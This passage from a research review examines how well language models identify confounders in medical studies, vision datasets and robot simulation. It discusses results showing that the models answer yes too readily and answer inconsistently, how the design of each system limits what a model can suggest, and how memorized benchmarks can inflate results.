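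In late 2024, they asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the candidate variables. The direct question described people assigned to take "a certain medication X", some of whom did not take it, and asked whether a given variable was a confounder for the effect of taking X on mortality. The indirect method used two questions, one about the variable and mortality and the other about the variable and the decision to take X. Each question followed three worked examples, and the models had to reason step by step. GPT-4o and Claude answered each question ten times, and o1-preview answered each once.

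The questions did not name the trial, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model could help with a study that has no published list of confounders. In a separate check, they asked GPT-4o and Claude about confounders in the Coronary Drug Project. Both models mentioned the placebo group, which was not in the question, so text about the trial was probably in their training data.

The table shows how the models answered the direct question, with the number of variables that the appendix lists in each group.

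| Group | Variables | Examples | Called confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 1980 list | 41 | Age, smoking, blood pressure | Mostly |
| Added in 2016 | 10 | Diuretics at follow-up | Less than half the time by Claude and o1-preview |
| Added by experts in 2024 | 19 | Depression, diabetes, education | 53–63% |
| Trimmed by experts in 2024 | 19 | Cholesterol, heart rate | Far more often than the variables experts had added |
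| Non-confounders | 60 | Hair loss, short-sightedness | More often than the 2016 additions by Claude and o1-preview |

All 19 trimmed variables come from the 1980 list, and the experts removed them in 2024 because they found no evidence of a link. The models seem to do well on the 1980 list and badly on the trimmed variables, but any model that accepts the whole list must disagree with the 2024 experts on all 19. When Claude had to answer the direct question without reasoning, it accepted every variable on the 1980 list, including the 19 trimmed ones, and nearly all the non-confounders.

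### How a habit of saying yes looks like knowledge

With the indirect method, GPT-4o classified 81.9% of all candidates as confounders, Claude 89.5% and o1-preview 93.6%. The direct question produced lower rates, between 58.7% and 71.9%.

The scoring of the indirect method contributed to this. A variable counted as a confounder if the model said it caused, or was statistically related to, both mortality and the decision to take X. Swollen ankles are a sign of heart failure, so they are related to mortality even if they don't cause death. Under this rule, o1-preview linked every candidate to mortality.

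To see whether a model can tell confounders from other variables, one has to compare two rates:

- h, the share of real confounders to which it answers yes;
- f, the share of other variables to which it answers yes.

Huntington-Klein and Murray give h as 80–86% and f as 65–74% for Claude with the indirect method, one of the better results. (Both are below the 89.5% they report for all candidates together, so they may have counted the answers differently.) If a designer has 100 candidates, 20 of which are real confounders, a model with h = 83% and f = 70% accepts about 17 of the confounders and 56 of the other 80 variables. Only 23% of the variables it accepts are confounders, compared with 20% if the designer had picked at random.

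Frequent yes answers also make a model look consistent. On the variables that the researchers compared, o1-preview gave the same verdict with both methods 87.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.16. It is defined as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that p_e was about 85%, because two sets of answers that are nearly all yes can hardly help agreeing.

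When the models' answers did vary, it was often for reasons irrelevant to whether a variable was a confounder. Huntington-Klein and Murray sorted variables by whether a model called them confounders never, sometimes or always. Changing only the order of the multiple-choice options moved 36.7% of variables to a different category for Claude and 65.7% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, 16.3% of variables switched between never and always. Even with the wording unchanged, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for just 40.1% of variables under the indirect method.

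Models also tend to say yes outside this trial. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on six published causal diagrams by asking whether one variable in each pair directly caused the other. In 68 of the 72 combinations of model and diagram, recall (the share of real links that the model accepted) was higher than precision (the share of accepted links that were real). On a medical diagram called Hepar2, the larger models accepted 59% of the real links, but fewer than 9% of the links they accepted were real. Few-shot examples and step-by-step reasoning often led the models to accept more links without a comparable gain in precision.

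Some of these errors would matter less to a designer looking for confounds. A model that mistakes an indirect cause for a direct one has still found something that may need varying. Kumar and colleagues found that models made this error in 40.0% of the relevant pairs and reversed cause and effect in 36.0%. But the models also accepted 28.2% of pairs that had no direct, indirect or reversed causal link.

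### Whether documentation explains the pattern

The results for the Coronary Drug Project may reflect frequency bias. Models accepted the 1980 confounders, which have been in print for more than four decades, more readily than the later additions. This would fit Feng and colleagues' finding that models recognize causal relations better when the relations occur often in training text.

Huntington-Klein and Murray did not count any documents, however, and the groups differ in other ways. The 1980 list already included all ten variables added in 2016, such as diuretics, digitalis and a history of angina, but as measured at the start of the trial. The 2016 study added the follow-up measurements. The literature on angina is unlikely to be thin, though a paper may well discuss angina as a confounder at one time and not the other.

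The timing is a defensible reason for models to say no. The question omitted that medication X was a placebo. If X were an active drug, taking it could lead a patient to use diuretics at follow-up, and epidemiologists do not normally treat consequences of an exposure as confounders. But the timing can't be the whole explanation, because 24 of the 41 variables on the 1980 list were also measured at follow-up.

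The variables that experts added are harder to reconcile with frequency bias. They include depression, diabetes, high blood pressure and alcohol, which must be among the most discussed influences on health, but the models accepted only 53–63% of the additions. The models accepted the trimmed variables much more often, although that group includes less familiar ones such as serum alkaline phosphatase.

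Disagreement with the experts may not always be a mistake either. Huntington-Klein and Murray acknowledge that they can't prove the experts right, though they think the models' inconsistency makes it less likely that the models knew better. Some of the 60 non-confounders are debatable. They include "cigarettes per day", although "cigarette smoking" is on the 1980 list, and "insulin use", although the experts added diabetes. Both were classed as non-confounders because the trial collected them only from a sample of patients, which a model could not have known.

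The test also measured recognition, so it cannot show which variables would have appeared on a proposal list.

### Lists checked against an expert answer

Huntington-Klein and Murray promised to release their code so that others could test later models, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. *CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, comes closest on the tendency to say yes. Gao, Lin and Hu tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on scenarios that included 20 with no causal relation. Every model claimed a relation in at least one of the 20.

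That standard is demanding, because a model that erred on a random 10% of such scenarios would have an 88% chance of failing at least once. The result therefore does not establish that newer models answer yes as often as those of 2024. Gao and colleagues also tested whether models could identify confounders, but only as a pass-or-fail check that they left out of the overall score.

The closest newer test of how well models name confounders is a May 2026 conference abstract by Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk, *General-Purpose Versus Domain-Specific AI for Systematic Confounder Identification in Multiple Sclerosis*. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 to list confounders for a comparison of two multiple sclerosis drugs. They then checked the lists against those defined by IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medicines. Claude named 89% of IQWiG's 28 confounders and Gemini named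 43%.

Claude's precision was 43%. If that means the share of its listed variables that were correct, it named about 58 variables to find 25 of the 28. A long list raises recall, as a tendency to answer yes does, although here the model had to produce the variables itself. One incorrect entry was the patient's insurance status, which IQWiG had explicitly excluded. A study designer would probably want to see such a suggestion, even if only to reject it, so low precision is a smaller problem for a first list than for an official submission.

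The abstract also reports that a third system, Regulaido, matched Claude's recall with perfect precision. According to The Evidence Base's *Comparing general-purpose and domain-specific AI in confounder identification for HTA submissions*, the researchers' company, PHAROS Labs, develops Regulaido and sponsored the interview. Regulaido draws its answers from regulatory databases, so it could have looked up the answer if they contain IQWiG's paper. The company benefits if the general models look worse, so Claude's high recall is the more credible part of the result.

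Aziz and Brookhart found omissions that frequency bias does not easily explain. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed* (2025), they asked GPT-4o and o1 to draw causal diagrams for a study of statins and heart disease. They chose this topic because much has been written about it. They checked the 15 diagrams for seven factors from a standard heart-disease risk score. Seven diagrams contained six of the factors, but race was missing from all 15. The three diagrams from o1 also left out cholesterol, which statins are prescribed to lower.

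Not every factor in a risk score is a confounder, since a factor can raise the risk of disease without affecting who takes statins. Cholesterol clearly affects both. Models can evidently leave out even heavily documented factors. They may have left out race because developers trained them to be cautious about it, but that would not explain why they left out cholesterol.

### Three unmeasured confounders for four studies

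In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) made a request closer to one a study designer would make. They gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the details of four published studies, including the confounders each study had measured. For each study, they asked each model to name three unmeasured confounders.

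The four models' answers overlapped heavily. For smoking and pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, all four named exposure to hazards at work and genetic predisposition. For weight loss and back pain, all four named the physical demands of work and sleep quality. For industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, all four named diet, and three also named physical activity. The answers varied more for the study of Alzheimer's drugs and survival. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini named socioeconomic status and disease severity, while ChatGPT named diet, sleep and stress. Agreement between models, like agreement between one model's repeated answers, does not show that the lists are complete.

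Xiang and colleagues judged all the suggestions biologically or epidemiologically reasonable but had no known answer to check them against. Most suggestions about health would meet that standard. Gemini's list for the Alzheimer's study includes adherence to treatment, which comes after the choice of drug and so is not an ordinary confounder of that choice. DeepSeek's list for the smoking study includes secondhand smoke, although smoking in the household was one of the exposures the study examined.

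A reasonable suggestion may also be too weak to matter. The E-value, which the models had to calculate in the same test, gives the minimum strength that an unmeasured confounder would need to explain away an association completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

The smoking study reported an effect of 2.132 for people who had ever smoked, so the E-value is about 3.7. Hazards at work would have to be associated with both smoking and fibrosis by risk ratios of at least 3.7 each to explain the whole result. Three of the four models calculated the E-values correctly, but nobody tested whether the confounders the models named were that strong.

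An experiment with a better standard, a large randomized trial, suggests that plausibility is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Interpretable Clinical Decision Making Through Causal Graphs*, Ahsen, Kittani and colleagues had four language models and three human teams draw causal diagrams for a study of steroids and COVID-19, using a supplied list of variables. The researchers used the diagrams to choose which variables to adjust for, then compared the resulting estimates with those of the trial. Clinicians who did not know which diagrams came from people rated the links from 0 to 3, and the average was 2.37 for the language models and 2.38 for the people.

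The diagram from OpenAI's o3 had the lowest plausibility rating, 2.25, but its estimates fell within the trial's confidence intervals most often, 62.4% of the time. The other diagrams scored between 57.3% and 61.6%, and adjusting for age alone scored 59.7%, so by this measure most of the confounders that people or models had chosen made little difference.

None of the suggestions that Xiang and colleagues collected concerned measurement or record-keeping. Access to healthcare, which Claude and DeepSeek named for the Alzheimer's study, comes closest, because people who see doctors more often have fuller records. But no model suggested that clinics might record diagnoses differently or laboratories might measure pollutants differently. Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *CAN LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, report similar suggestions for a sleep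 dataset, namely depression, flexible working hours and socioeconomic status.

Each list had only three places, so the absence of measurement problems is weak evidence that the models could not have named them. Epidemiologists treat confounding as one of several kinds of bias and usually discuss faulty measurement under another heading, so a model that left it out may have answered the question correctly. A designer who asks for "confounders" in a machine-learning dataset may get a similarly narrow answer without having meant to exclude measurement problems.

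The expert lists have the same restriction. The 60 non-confounders for the Coronary Drug Project include the date a patient entered the study and the cloudiness of the blood sample, which Huntington-Klein and Murray classify as administrative data. Either could be a confound in a machine-learning dataset if a laboratory changed its procedures halfway through. A model that matched the experts on every variable would have rejected both.

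## What language models propose for vision and robotics

In the medical tests, an answer could count as right only if it fit the experts' idea of a confounder. Researchers in vision and robotics have built language models into larger systems, and the design of each system determines what the model sees, what it may name, which suggestions are discarded and how the rest are tested. A confound can be excluded at any of these stages, so its absence from the results is weak evidence that the model could not have named it.

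### Objects that often appear with a class

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to find objects that mislead multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. One of these models, Llama-3.2, recognized a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes that contained one, but in only 83% of pictures that showed one in an unusual place such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant in the picture, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

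In the procedure, which shares the paper's name, the researchers give GPT-4 only the name of a class, such as "fire hydrant", and ask it to list objects or background elements that commonly appear in images of that class. They collect 32 suggestions for each class, then ask GPT-4 several yes-or-no questions about each one and keep only the suggestions that pass every question.

Next, an object detector called OWLv2 searches a large set of images for each remaining item, and the researchers rank the images by how confident the detector is. To measure recognition, they use only images that contain the target object. They take the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking and ask the multimodal model, in three wordings, whether it sees the object. The result for each item is

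gap = PA_s − PA_c,

where PA_s is the share of yes answers on images with the item and PA_c the share on images without it. They measure hallucination, meaning reports of an object that is not there, in the same way on images that lack the target. For each class, they keep only the item with the largest gap.

The table shows averages for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. The gaps are in percentage points and the last two columns in percent.

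| Model | Recognition gap | Largest gap from random rankings | Hallucination with the item | Hallucination without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.5 | – | 6.8 | 0.3 |

The largest of many gaps will be sizeable even if no item has any effect. To measure this, the researchers ranked the images at random 16 times and took the largest gap. It was more than half the size of each COCO gap for which they give a comparison. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes chosen for their strong shortcuts, random rankings gave Qwen2-VL a gap of 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 from SpurLens. SpurLens found larger gaps than chance for every model in the comparison, but the raw gaps overstate how much the items matter.

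Chance also complicates the comparison with an earlier method in which people helped to identify the cues. For GPT-4o-mini on HardImageNet, SpurLens found an average gap of 12.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the earlier method's ranking. But the best of 16 random rankings reached 9.1, so much of SpurLens's advantage may come from having many attempts.

The random figures cover only recognition. The researchers checked hallucination separately, without picking the largest gap, using Spurious ImageNet, a published set of pictures that contain a misleading cue but not the object. GPT-4o-mini reported the missing object in 3.2% of these pictures and in 0.3% of random images. The other three models in this check also hallucinated several times as often when the cue was present.

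Even a reliable gap doesn't prove that the item itself causes the model's errors, because the comparison uses different photographs. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be partly hidden or badly lit. A more direct test is to add the item to some photographs and remove it from others, as domain randomization would.

### What the request and the filters exclude

GPT-4 could not have named most obscure artifacts without breaking its instructions, which limited answers to physical items that are visible in an image and not part of the target object. File compression, a dead column of pixels and a lenient labelling rule are not physical items. The instructions also called for things that *commonly* appear, so typical answers are correct, and one version explicitly called for background elements. A list full of backgrounds is therefore not evidence of salience bias in GPT-4.

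The filters narrow the list further. One removes anything that has no definite outline in an image, such as "sunlight" or "algae". Another removes words that most people would not know, including any that are "very uncommon". For example, it removes "liana" but keeps "vine". A third removes pairs that nearly always occur together, such as a train and a railroad.

The third filter can exclude likely shortcuts. The more consistently two things occur together in training data, the more a model gains by using one to predict the other, so railway tracks are a strong candidate for a shortcut to recognizing trains. But the test needs photographs of trains both with and without tracks, and there may be too few without. The test is impossible for anything that is the same in every image, such as the camera in a factory that has only one.

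Hosseini and colleagues used the filters mainly because the detector has to be able to find each item. They acknowledge that filtering probably reduced the largest gaps they could measure. They also state that SpurLens is meant to reliably find some strong cues, but not necessarily all of them or even the strongest. The results support that limited aim, and a designer should not treat the output as a full list of what to vary.

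The researchers themselves found a fault in COCO's annotations. Keyboards, dining tables and sports balls often appear in its images without labels, so a model that correctly reports one can seem to be hallucinating. The researchers excluded those three classes from the hallucination results. Their request to GPT-4 gave it no reason to suggest this problem.

### Three models and a howler monkey

To check whether the results depend on GPT-4, the researchers also gave the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. They embedded every suggestion and matched each one from Gemini and Qwen with the most similar suggestion from GPT-4. A cosine similarity above 0.7 indicates nearly the same item. "Trees" and "pine trees", for example, score 0.80.

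| Model and dataset | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, HardImageNet | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Qwen, HardImageNet | 49.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini, COCO | 42.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen, COCO | 42.0% | 62.9% |

The researchers conclude that using GPT-4 introduces no significant bias. The overlap suggests that another model would have led to similar results, but it can't rule out a bias common to all three models. The measure also gives only the share of the other models' suggestions that GPT-4 matched, not the share of GPT-4's suggestions that the others missed.

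The paper prints all three lists for the howler monkey, a class in HardImageNet. They have 75 entries in total, and 12 items appear on all three, including water, rain, birds, fruit and trees. Every entry describes the scene rather than the camera, the image file or the labels. The lists had not yet gone through the filters for detectability and unusual words, so those filters cannot be the reason. The most likely explanation is the restrictions in the request, although the models might have given similar lists without them.

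The suggestions that differ between models are more useful to a designer than the ones they share. Between 30% and 40% of the other models' suggestions had no close match on GPT-4's list. Some of these were probably poor, but a second model did at least add new scene content to test.

Telling a vision model about a cue that a designer has found does little good. The researchers added a warning to the question, saying that the strongest cue for the class proves nothing about whether the object is present. The gap between images with and without the cue widened from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA, and narrowed from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama. Warnings that listed GPT-4's suggestions did not remove the gap either.

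### Starting from a classifier's mistakes

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model more than the name of a class. The system starts with a trained classifier and the mistakes it makes on one class, such as patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax).

It relies on a second model that has learned from pairs of images and texts, and so gives a picture and a matching sentence similar embeddings. The researchers translate the classifier's internal representation of each image into these embeddings and compute

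Δ = (average for correctly classified images) − (average for misclassified images).

The researchers then retrieve the sentences most similar to Δ from a large collection, 100 for medical images and 200 for photographs. These should describe what the correctly classified images have and the others lack. The researchers give GPT-4o the sentences, the task and the type of image, but no images. They also leave the name of the dataset and words such as "tube" or "background" out of the prompt. GPT-4o lists attributes that might bias the classifier and writes five test sentences for each. The system uses the test sentences to find images that seem to lack the attribute, and checks whether the classifier makes more errors on them.

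For pneumothorax, GPT-4o named chest tubes, the shortcut the researchers expected. The classifier detected about 98% of cases that seemed to have a tube and 31% of those that did not. For waterbirds, which mostly appear on water backgrounds in the dataset, GPT-4o named oceans, lakes and flight. Accuracy was 97.3% on flying waterbirds and 68.6% on the rest.

To reduce the classifier's reliance on shortcuts, the researchers retrained its last layer for each of these attributes, using images balanced for that attribute. The table gives results in percent for the group on which the shortcut does the most harm, such as pneumothorax patients without tubes. The middle column shows the best of 14 other methods for handling such groups, some of which need labels for the shortcut.

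| Dataset and known shortcut | Ordinary training | Best other method | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 69.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair, gender | 62.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Pneumothorax, chest tubes | 60.3 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Breast cancer (RSNA), calcifications | 69.8 | 72.3 | 76.4 |
| Breast abnormality (VinDr), calcifications | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

The 60.3% for patients without tubes is much higher than the earlier 31%, presumably because the two figures come from different groupings of patients, one by annotated tubes and the other by similarity to GPT-4o's sentences. Average performance fell by about one point or less on the medical datasets and by about four points on hair colour.

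A classifier's accuracy can vary with an attribute that isn't a confound. For pneumothorax, GPT-4o also named the size of the collapse, but a large collapse is easier to see. Calcifications are a sign of breast cancer that radiologists use, so calling them a shortcut is debatable. The system can report that the classifier does worse without them, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should use them.

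### What the sentences can mention

LADDER relies less on GPT-4o's knowledge from training than SpurLens does on GPT-4's. Retrieved sentences about pneumothorax mention chest tubes, so GPT-4o could identify the shortcut from what the sentences had in common, even if its training data didn't cover the problem. The main limit is that a person or program must have mentioned the confound somewhere in the collection of sentences.

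A captioning program wrote the sentences for the photographs. They describe scenes such as a gull on a dock with boats behind it, or a bird on a branch in a bamboo forest. Such captions describe what a picture shows and are unlikely to mention which camera took it or how the file was saved, so camera and compression traces could affect the classifier without appearing in any sentence.

The chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but the reports came from a separate collection, MIMIC-CXR, and described other images. The reports could still reveal the tubes, because radiologists everywhere mention tubes, but not anything peculiar to the NIH archive.

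The sentences about mammograms were narrower still. Researchers had generated them from templates that cover masses, calcifications, breast density and a few other findings, with details such as position and depth. One template states that there is calcification in the right breast. GPT-4o could find the expected shortcut because it was one of the findings in the templates, which did not cover faults in the detector.

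An experiment with a planted confound supports this reading. The researchers added a yellow box and a red box to photographs of birds. In 95% of the training images of one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one, and in the other class the positions were random. GPT-4o's first hypothesis correctly named the relative position of the boxes, a far stranger confound than a water background. But the researchers had also used GPT-4o to write detailed captions that described the boxes and their positions. If the captions had mentioned only the birds, GPT-4o would have had no information from which to infer the confound.

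Better captions also helped a little on ordinary photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group was 91.4% with captions by BLIP, an older captioning program, and 93.1% with captions by GPT-4o. The researchers also criticize an earlier system, HiBug, for producing superficial keywords. HiBug asks a language model for possible biases without showing it any text from the data. Superficial keywords would be expected if a model with little information falls back on typical answers, but the researchers did not include HiBug in their accuracy comparisons.

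### A named artifact in the file header

In another test, Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o records instead of sentences. The records were for mammograms of cancer patients whom the classifier had identified correctly, with 13 fields per patient. Some fields described the patient, such as age and breast implants, and others described the image, such as the hospital site, the machine number and settings from the file header.

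GPT-4o suggested several attributes that might bias the classifier, and the researchers checked them against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between images with two values of photometric interpretation, a header field that specifies whether the lowest pixel values stand for white or black. Mount Sinai's inverted Fujifilm images, which Zech and colleagues found only by looking through images by hand, differed from the hospital's other images in much the same way.

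So a language model can name an obscure pipeline artifact when it is given the relevant field. That is much easier than suggesting inverted greys to a designer who has only mentioned mammograms. The researchers had already chosen the fields, and GPT-4o could not use any they left out.

The evidence that the artifact misleads the classifier is also incomplete. GPT-4o saw only patients whom the classifier had classified correctly, so a value they shared might have been common among all patients. The later accuracy comparison partly addresses this. However, images with one photometric interpretation may come mostly from one machine or one hospital. The two example patients in the paper have the same machine number and the same interpretation. If that pattern is general, the 10-point gap could be due to the machine or its patients, in which case reversing the greys would not remove it.

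### Choosing ranges from a simulator's list

Both vision systems look for confounds in a trained model. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to design the domain randomization for three robot tasks.

GPT-4 first writes a reward function, and the researchers use it to train the robot's controller in the ordinary simulator. They then change one physical parameter at a time, such as friction or added weight, and record the range of values in which the controller still works. They call these ranges a reward-aware physics prior. GPT-4 receives the list of parameters with their ranges, chooses which to randomize and how widely, and gives its reasons. The researchers collect 16 of these designs, train a controller on each and test all the controllers on the real robot.

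In the main test, a four-legged robot had to run along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second. All rows in the table use the same reward function and differ only in their randomization.

| Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's designs, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Full ranges from the physics prior | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Design by human researchers | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
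| Random ranges within the physics prior | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4, given only parameter names | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, given very wide ranges | 0.08 | 0.28 |

GPT-4's best design reached 1.83 metres per second and always finished the track, but the researchers could identify it only after testing all 16 designs on the robot. The average of the 16 is therefore the fairer comparison with a single human design. On average, the robot ran faster with GPT-4's designs than with the human one but did not get quite as far.

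The last two rows show how much GPT-4 depended on the physics prior. In each case, 15 of the 16 controllers moved jerkily and dangerously, and the researchers counted them as not moving. An average of 0.09 implies that the remaining controller ran at about 1.4 metres per second. GPT-4 evidently knew that friction and weight affect a running robot, but not which values would work in this simulator. For example, the very wide ranges allowed the centre of mass to shift by up to 10 units in either direction, whereas the physics prior allowed 0.1.

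GPT-4 contributed something beyond the prior. Its designs did better than both random ranges and the full ranges, and its explanations were sensible. For instance, it chose a low range for bounciness because the robot was supposed to run, not bounce. Ma and colleagues also tried two established search methods that adjust the ranges after tests on the real robot. The better one reached 1.46 metres per second and finished the track every time.

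### Who wrote the list

Researchers mostly chose the factors themselves. For the running robot, Ma and colleagues assembled 13 parameters from the simulator's documentation and removed settings that had no effect. The list included four joint properties that the human design had not randomized, so some of GPT-4's advantage over that design may come from the longer list that the researchers gave it.

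The researchers listed the parameters that could be varied, and GPT-4 was free to leave some out. In the three sample designs that the paper prints, it used all 39: 13 for running, 10 for a robot hand that turns a cube, and 16 for a robot that balances on a yoga ball. GPT-4 therefore contributed only the ranges in these samples.

With GPT-4's designs, the hand turned the cube by 4.67 radians on average in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 with the human design. But it dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, while with the human design it held on for the full 20.

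The yoga ball is the most interesting case because the simulator treated it as rigid, whereas a real yoga ball is hollow and changes shape under the robot's feet. The researchers noticed this important omission and included it in the information they gave GPT-4, which only had to find a substitute on the list. GPT-4 could not add softness to the simulator, so it varied the bounciness of both the robot and the ball. According to its output, varying the robot's bounciness could imitate the unpredictability of contact with a ball that changes shape. The robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, on a tether, and for more than four minutes in outdoor runs at limited speed. The researchers did not test other ways of randomizing this task, so the contribution of GPT-4's ranges is unknown.

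None of the three lists includes sensor noise or delay. If a loose connector made the robot's joint readings arrive late, GPT-4 would have had no listed factor for that delay. Ma and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 would think of such faults, so their success is no evidence either way. They argue that GPT-4 had not memorized the published ranges, since it would otherwise have produced workable ones without the prior. This argument is reasonable for the ranges, but it does not apply to the choice of factors, because every version of the request listed their names.

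### Separating the model's bias from the system's

For each kind of confound, the table gives examples that the systems named. LADDER has two columns because its two sources of information led to different kinds of suggestions.

| Kind | SpurLens | LADDER, sentences | LADDER, records | DrEureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, subject or physics | Bird feeder | Ocean, chest tubes | Age, implants | Friction, ball mass |
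| Sensor or viewpoint | Outside the request | None reported | View of the breast | Not on the lists |
| Data pipeline | Outside the request | None reported | Photometric interpretation | Not on the lists |
| Annotation | Outside the request | None reported | None reported | Not on the lists |

The column for LADDER's records is the only one with a pipeline artifact and the only one in which the model saw information about the files. The empty cells in the other columns don't measure frequency bias or salience bias, because even a model with thorough knowledge of scanners would have left them empty without that information.

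Filters can also exaggerate a real bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names each famous confound with probability 0.6 and each obscure one with probability 0.3. A detectability filter then keeps 90% of the famous suggestions and 10% of the obscure ones. A famous confound is named and kept with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and an obscure one with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Anyone who saw only the final lists would find famous confounds 18 times as likely to appear, although the model was only twice as likely to name them.

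Researchers could isolate the effect of the filters by publishing the lists from before and after filtering, sorted by kind of confound. To isolate the effect of the request, they would need a second experiment in which the same model answers both the restricted request and an open one that allows any property of the images, files or labels. If sensor and pipeline faults were common in the open answers, the restriction would explain why they were absent from the restricted ones. If they were missing from both, the model would be the more likely cause.

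The discarded suggestions may be worth keeping for a designer, because a confound that is hard to find in existing photographs can be easy to randomize. SpurLens drops "sunlight" because a detector cannot draw a box around it, but a simulator can vary the light. Similarly, a short script can save each training image at a random compression quality, even if nobody can see the difference.

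## Telling memory from inference when a model names a known confound

A language model that names "background" as the likely confound in Waterbirds may have read a description of the dataset, which was built to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. It may instead have read that image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, or have inferred the problem from where ducks live. As with the metal token, we can't tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

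The difference matters for a dataset that nobody has written about. Suppose a model remembers a documented confound with probability m, and otherwise infers it with probability i. It then names documented confounds with probability

D = m + (1 − m) × i

and undocumented ones with probability U = i. If m is 0.8 and i is 0.3, the model names 86% of the documented confounds and 30% of the others. A test made up of famous shortcuts would report the 86%, but a designer with an unpublished fault should expect the 30%.

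### Benchmarks that models had memorized

The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are a common test of whether a program can tell a cause from its effect. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the first columns of the dataset's table and asked for the rest. GPT-4 filled in 61% of the remaining cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without a mistake. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 58% and 19%. A model could guess some cells from the variable names, but complete rows are much harder to guess, so the table was probably in both models' training data.

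That doesn't prove their answers about cause and effect came from it. The survey concludes that memorization had little influence, because the models' accuracy was much higher than their recall of the table would explain. But a model can learn that altitude affects temperature from any geography textbook. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that high accuracy on these pairs does not show that a model can infer causes, and notes that the dataset's creators do not guarantee that every answer is correct. A wrong answer in a benchmark could be useful, since a model that reproduces it has more likely read it than worked it out.

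Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data tables, including some that many machine-learning courses use. They gave the models several consecutive rows from a random place in a table and asked for the next row, word for word. GPT-4 could do this for four tables, including one of passengers on the Titanic. The researchers found that the models had memorized only the opening rows of two others, and they found no memorization of five newer or less accessible tables. Success in this test is conclusive evidence of memorization, because a model cannot infer exact values such as the measurements of a particular flower. Failure is only weak evidence that a model has not memorized a table, because the prompt may not bring out what the model has stored.

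The researchers then measured how much memory helped. They gave the models 20 examples from a table and asked them to predict an outcome for a new row, such as whether a passenger survived. They presented each table in four formats:

- the original;
- a version with slightly altered digits and disguised names and identifiers;
- a version with reworded column names, rounded numbers and no mention of the dataset's name;
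- a version with columns called X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled numbers.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The averages are calculated from the published results, and the average for new tables excludes one about a fictional spaceship.

| Tables | Original | Altered digits | Reworded | No column names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Five memorized tables, average | 89.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
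| Four new tables, average | 69.0 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 54.8 |

Rewording should not affect a model that reasons from the meaning of the columns, and it did not lower GPT-4's performance on the new tables. Performance fell by 6.4 points on the memorized tables, which is good evidence that GPT-4 had drawn on memory. Half of that drop came from the Titanic table, where the researchers had disguised the passengers' names. GPT-4 may have known from the original names who survived.

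Models can also recall causal diagrams from memory instead of inferring them. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested models on diagrams from a widely used online collection. Given only the name of one diagram, Alarm, a model listed all its variables. It must have recalled them, because they can't be inferred from the word "alarm".

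### Hiding the name of the dataset

The simplest precaution is to leave out the dataset's name, as Ghosh and colleagues did when GPT-4o named oceans and lakes for the waterbirds. A description can still identify the dataset. *DMCD* (2026), which presents a system for drawing causal diagrams, checked for this by giving the system's language model the variable descriptions and asking which paper had used the dataset. It found no evidence that the system's results came from memorized diagrams, but it warns that variable names alone give strong clues.

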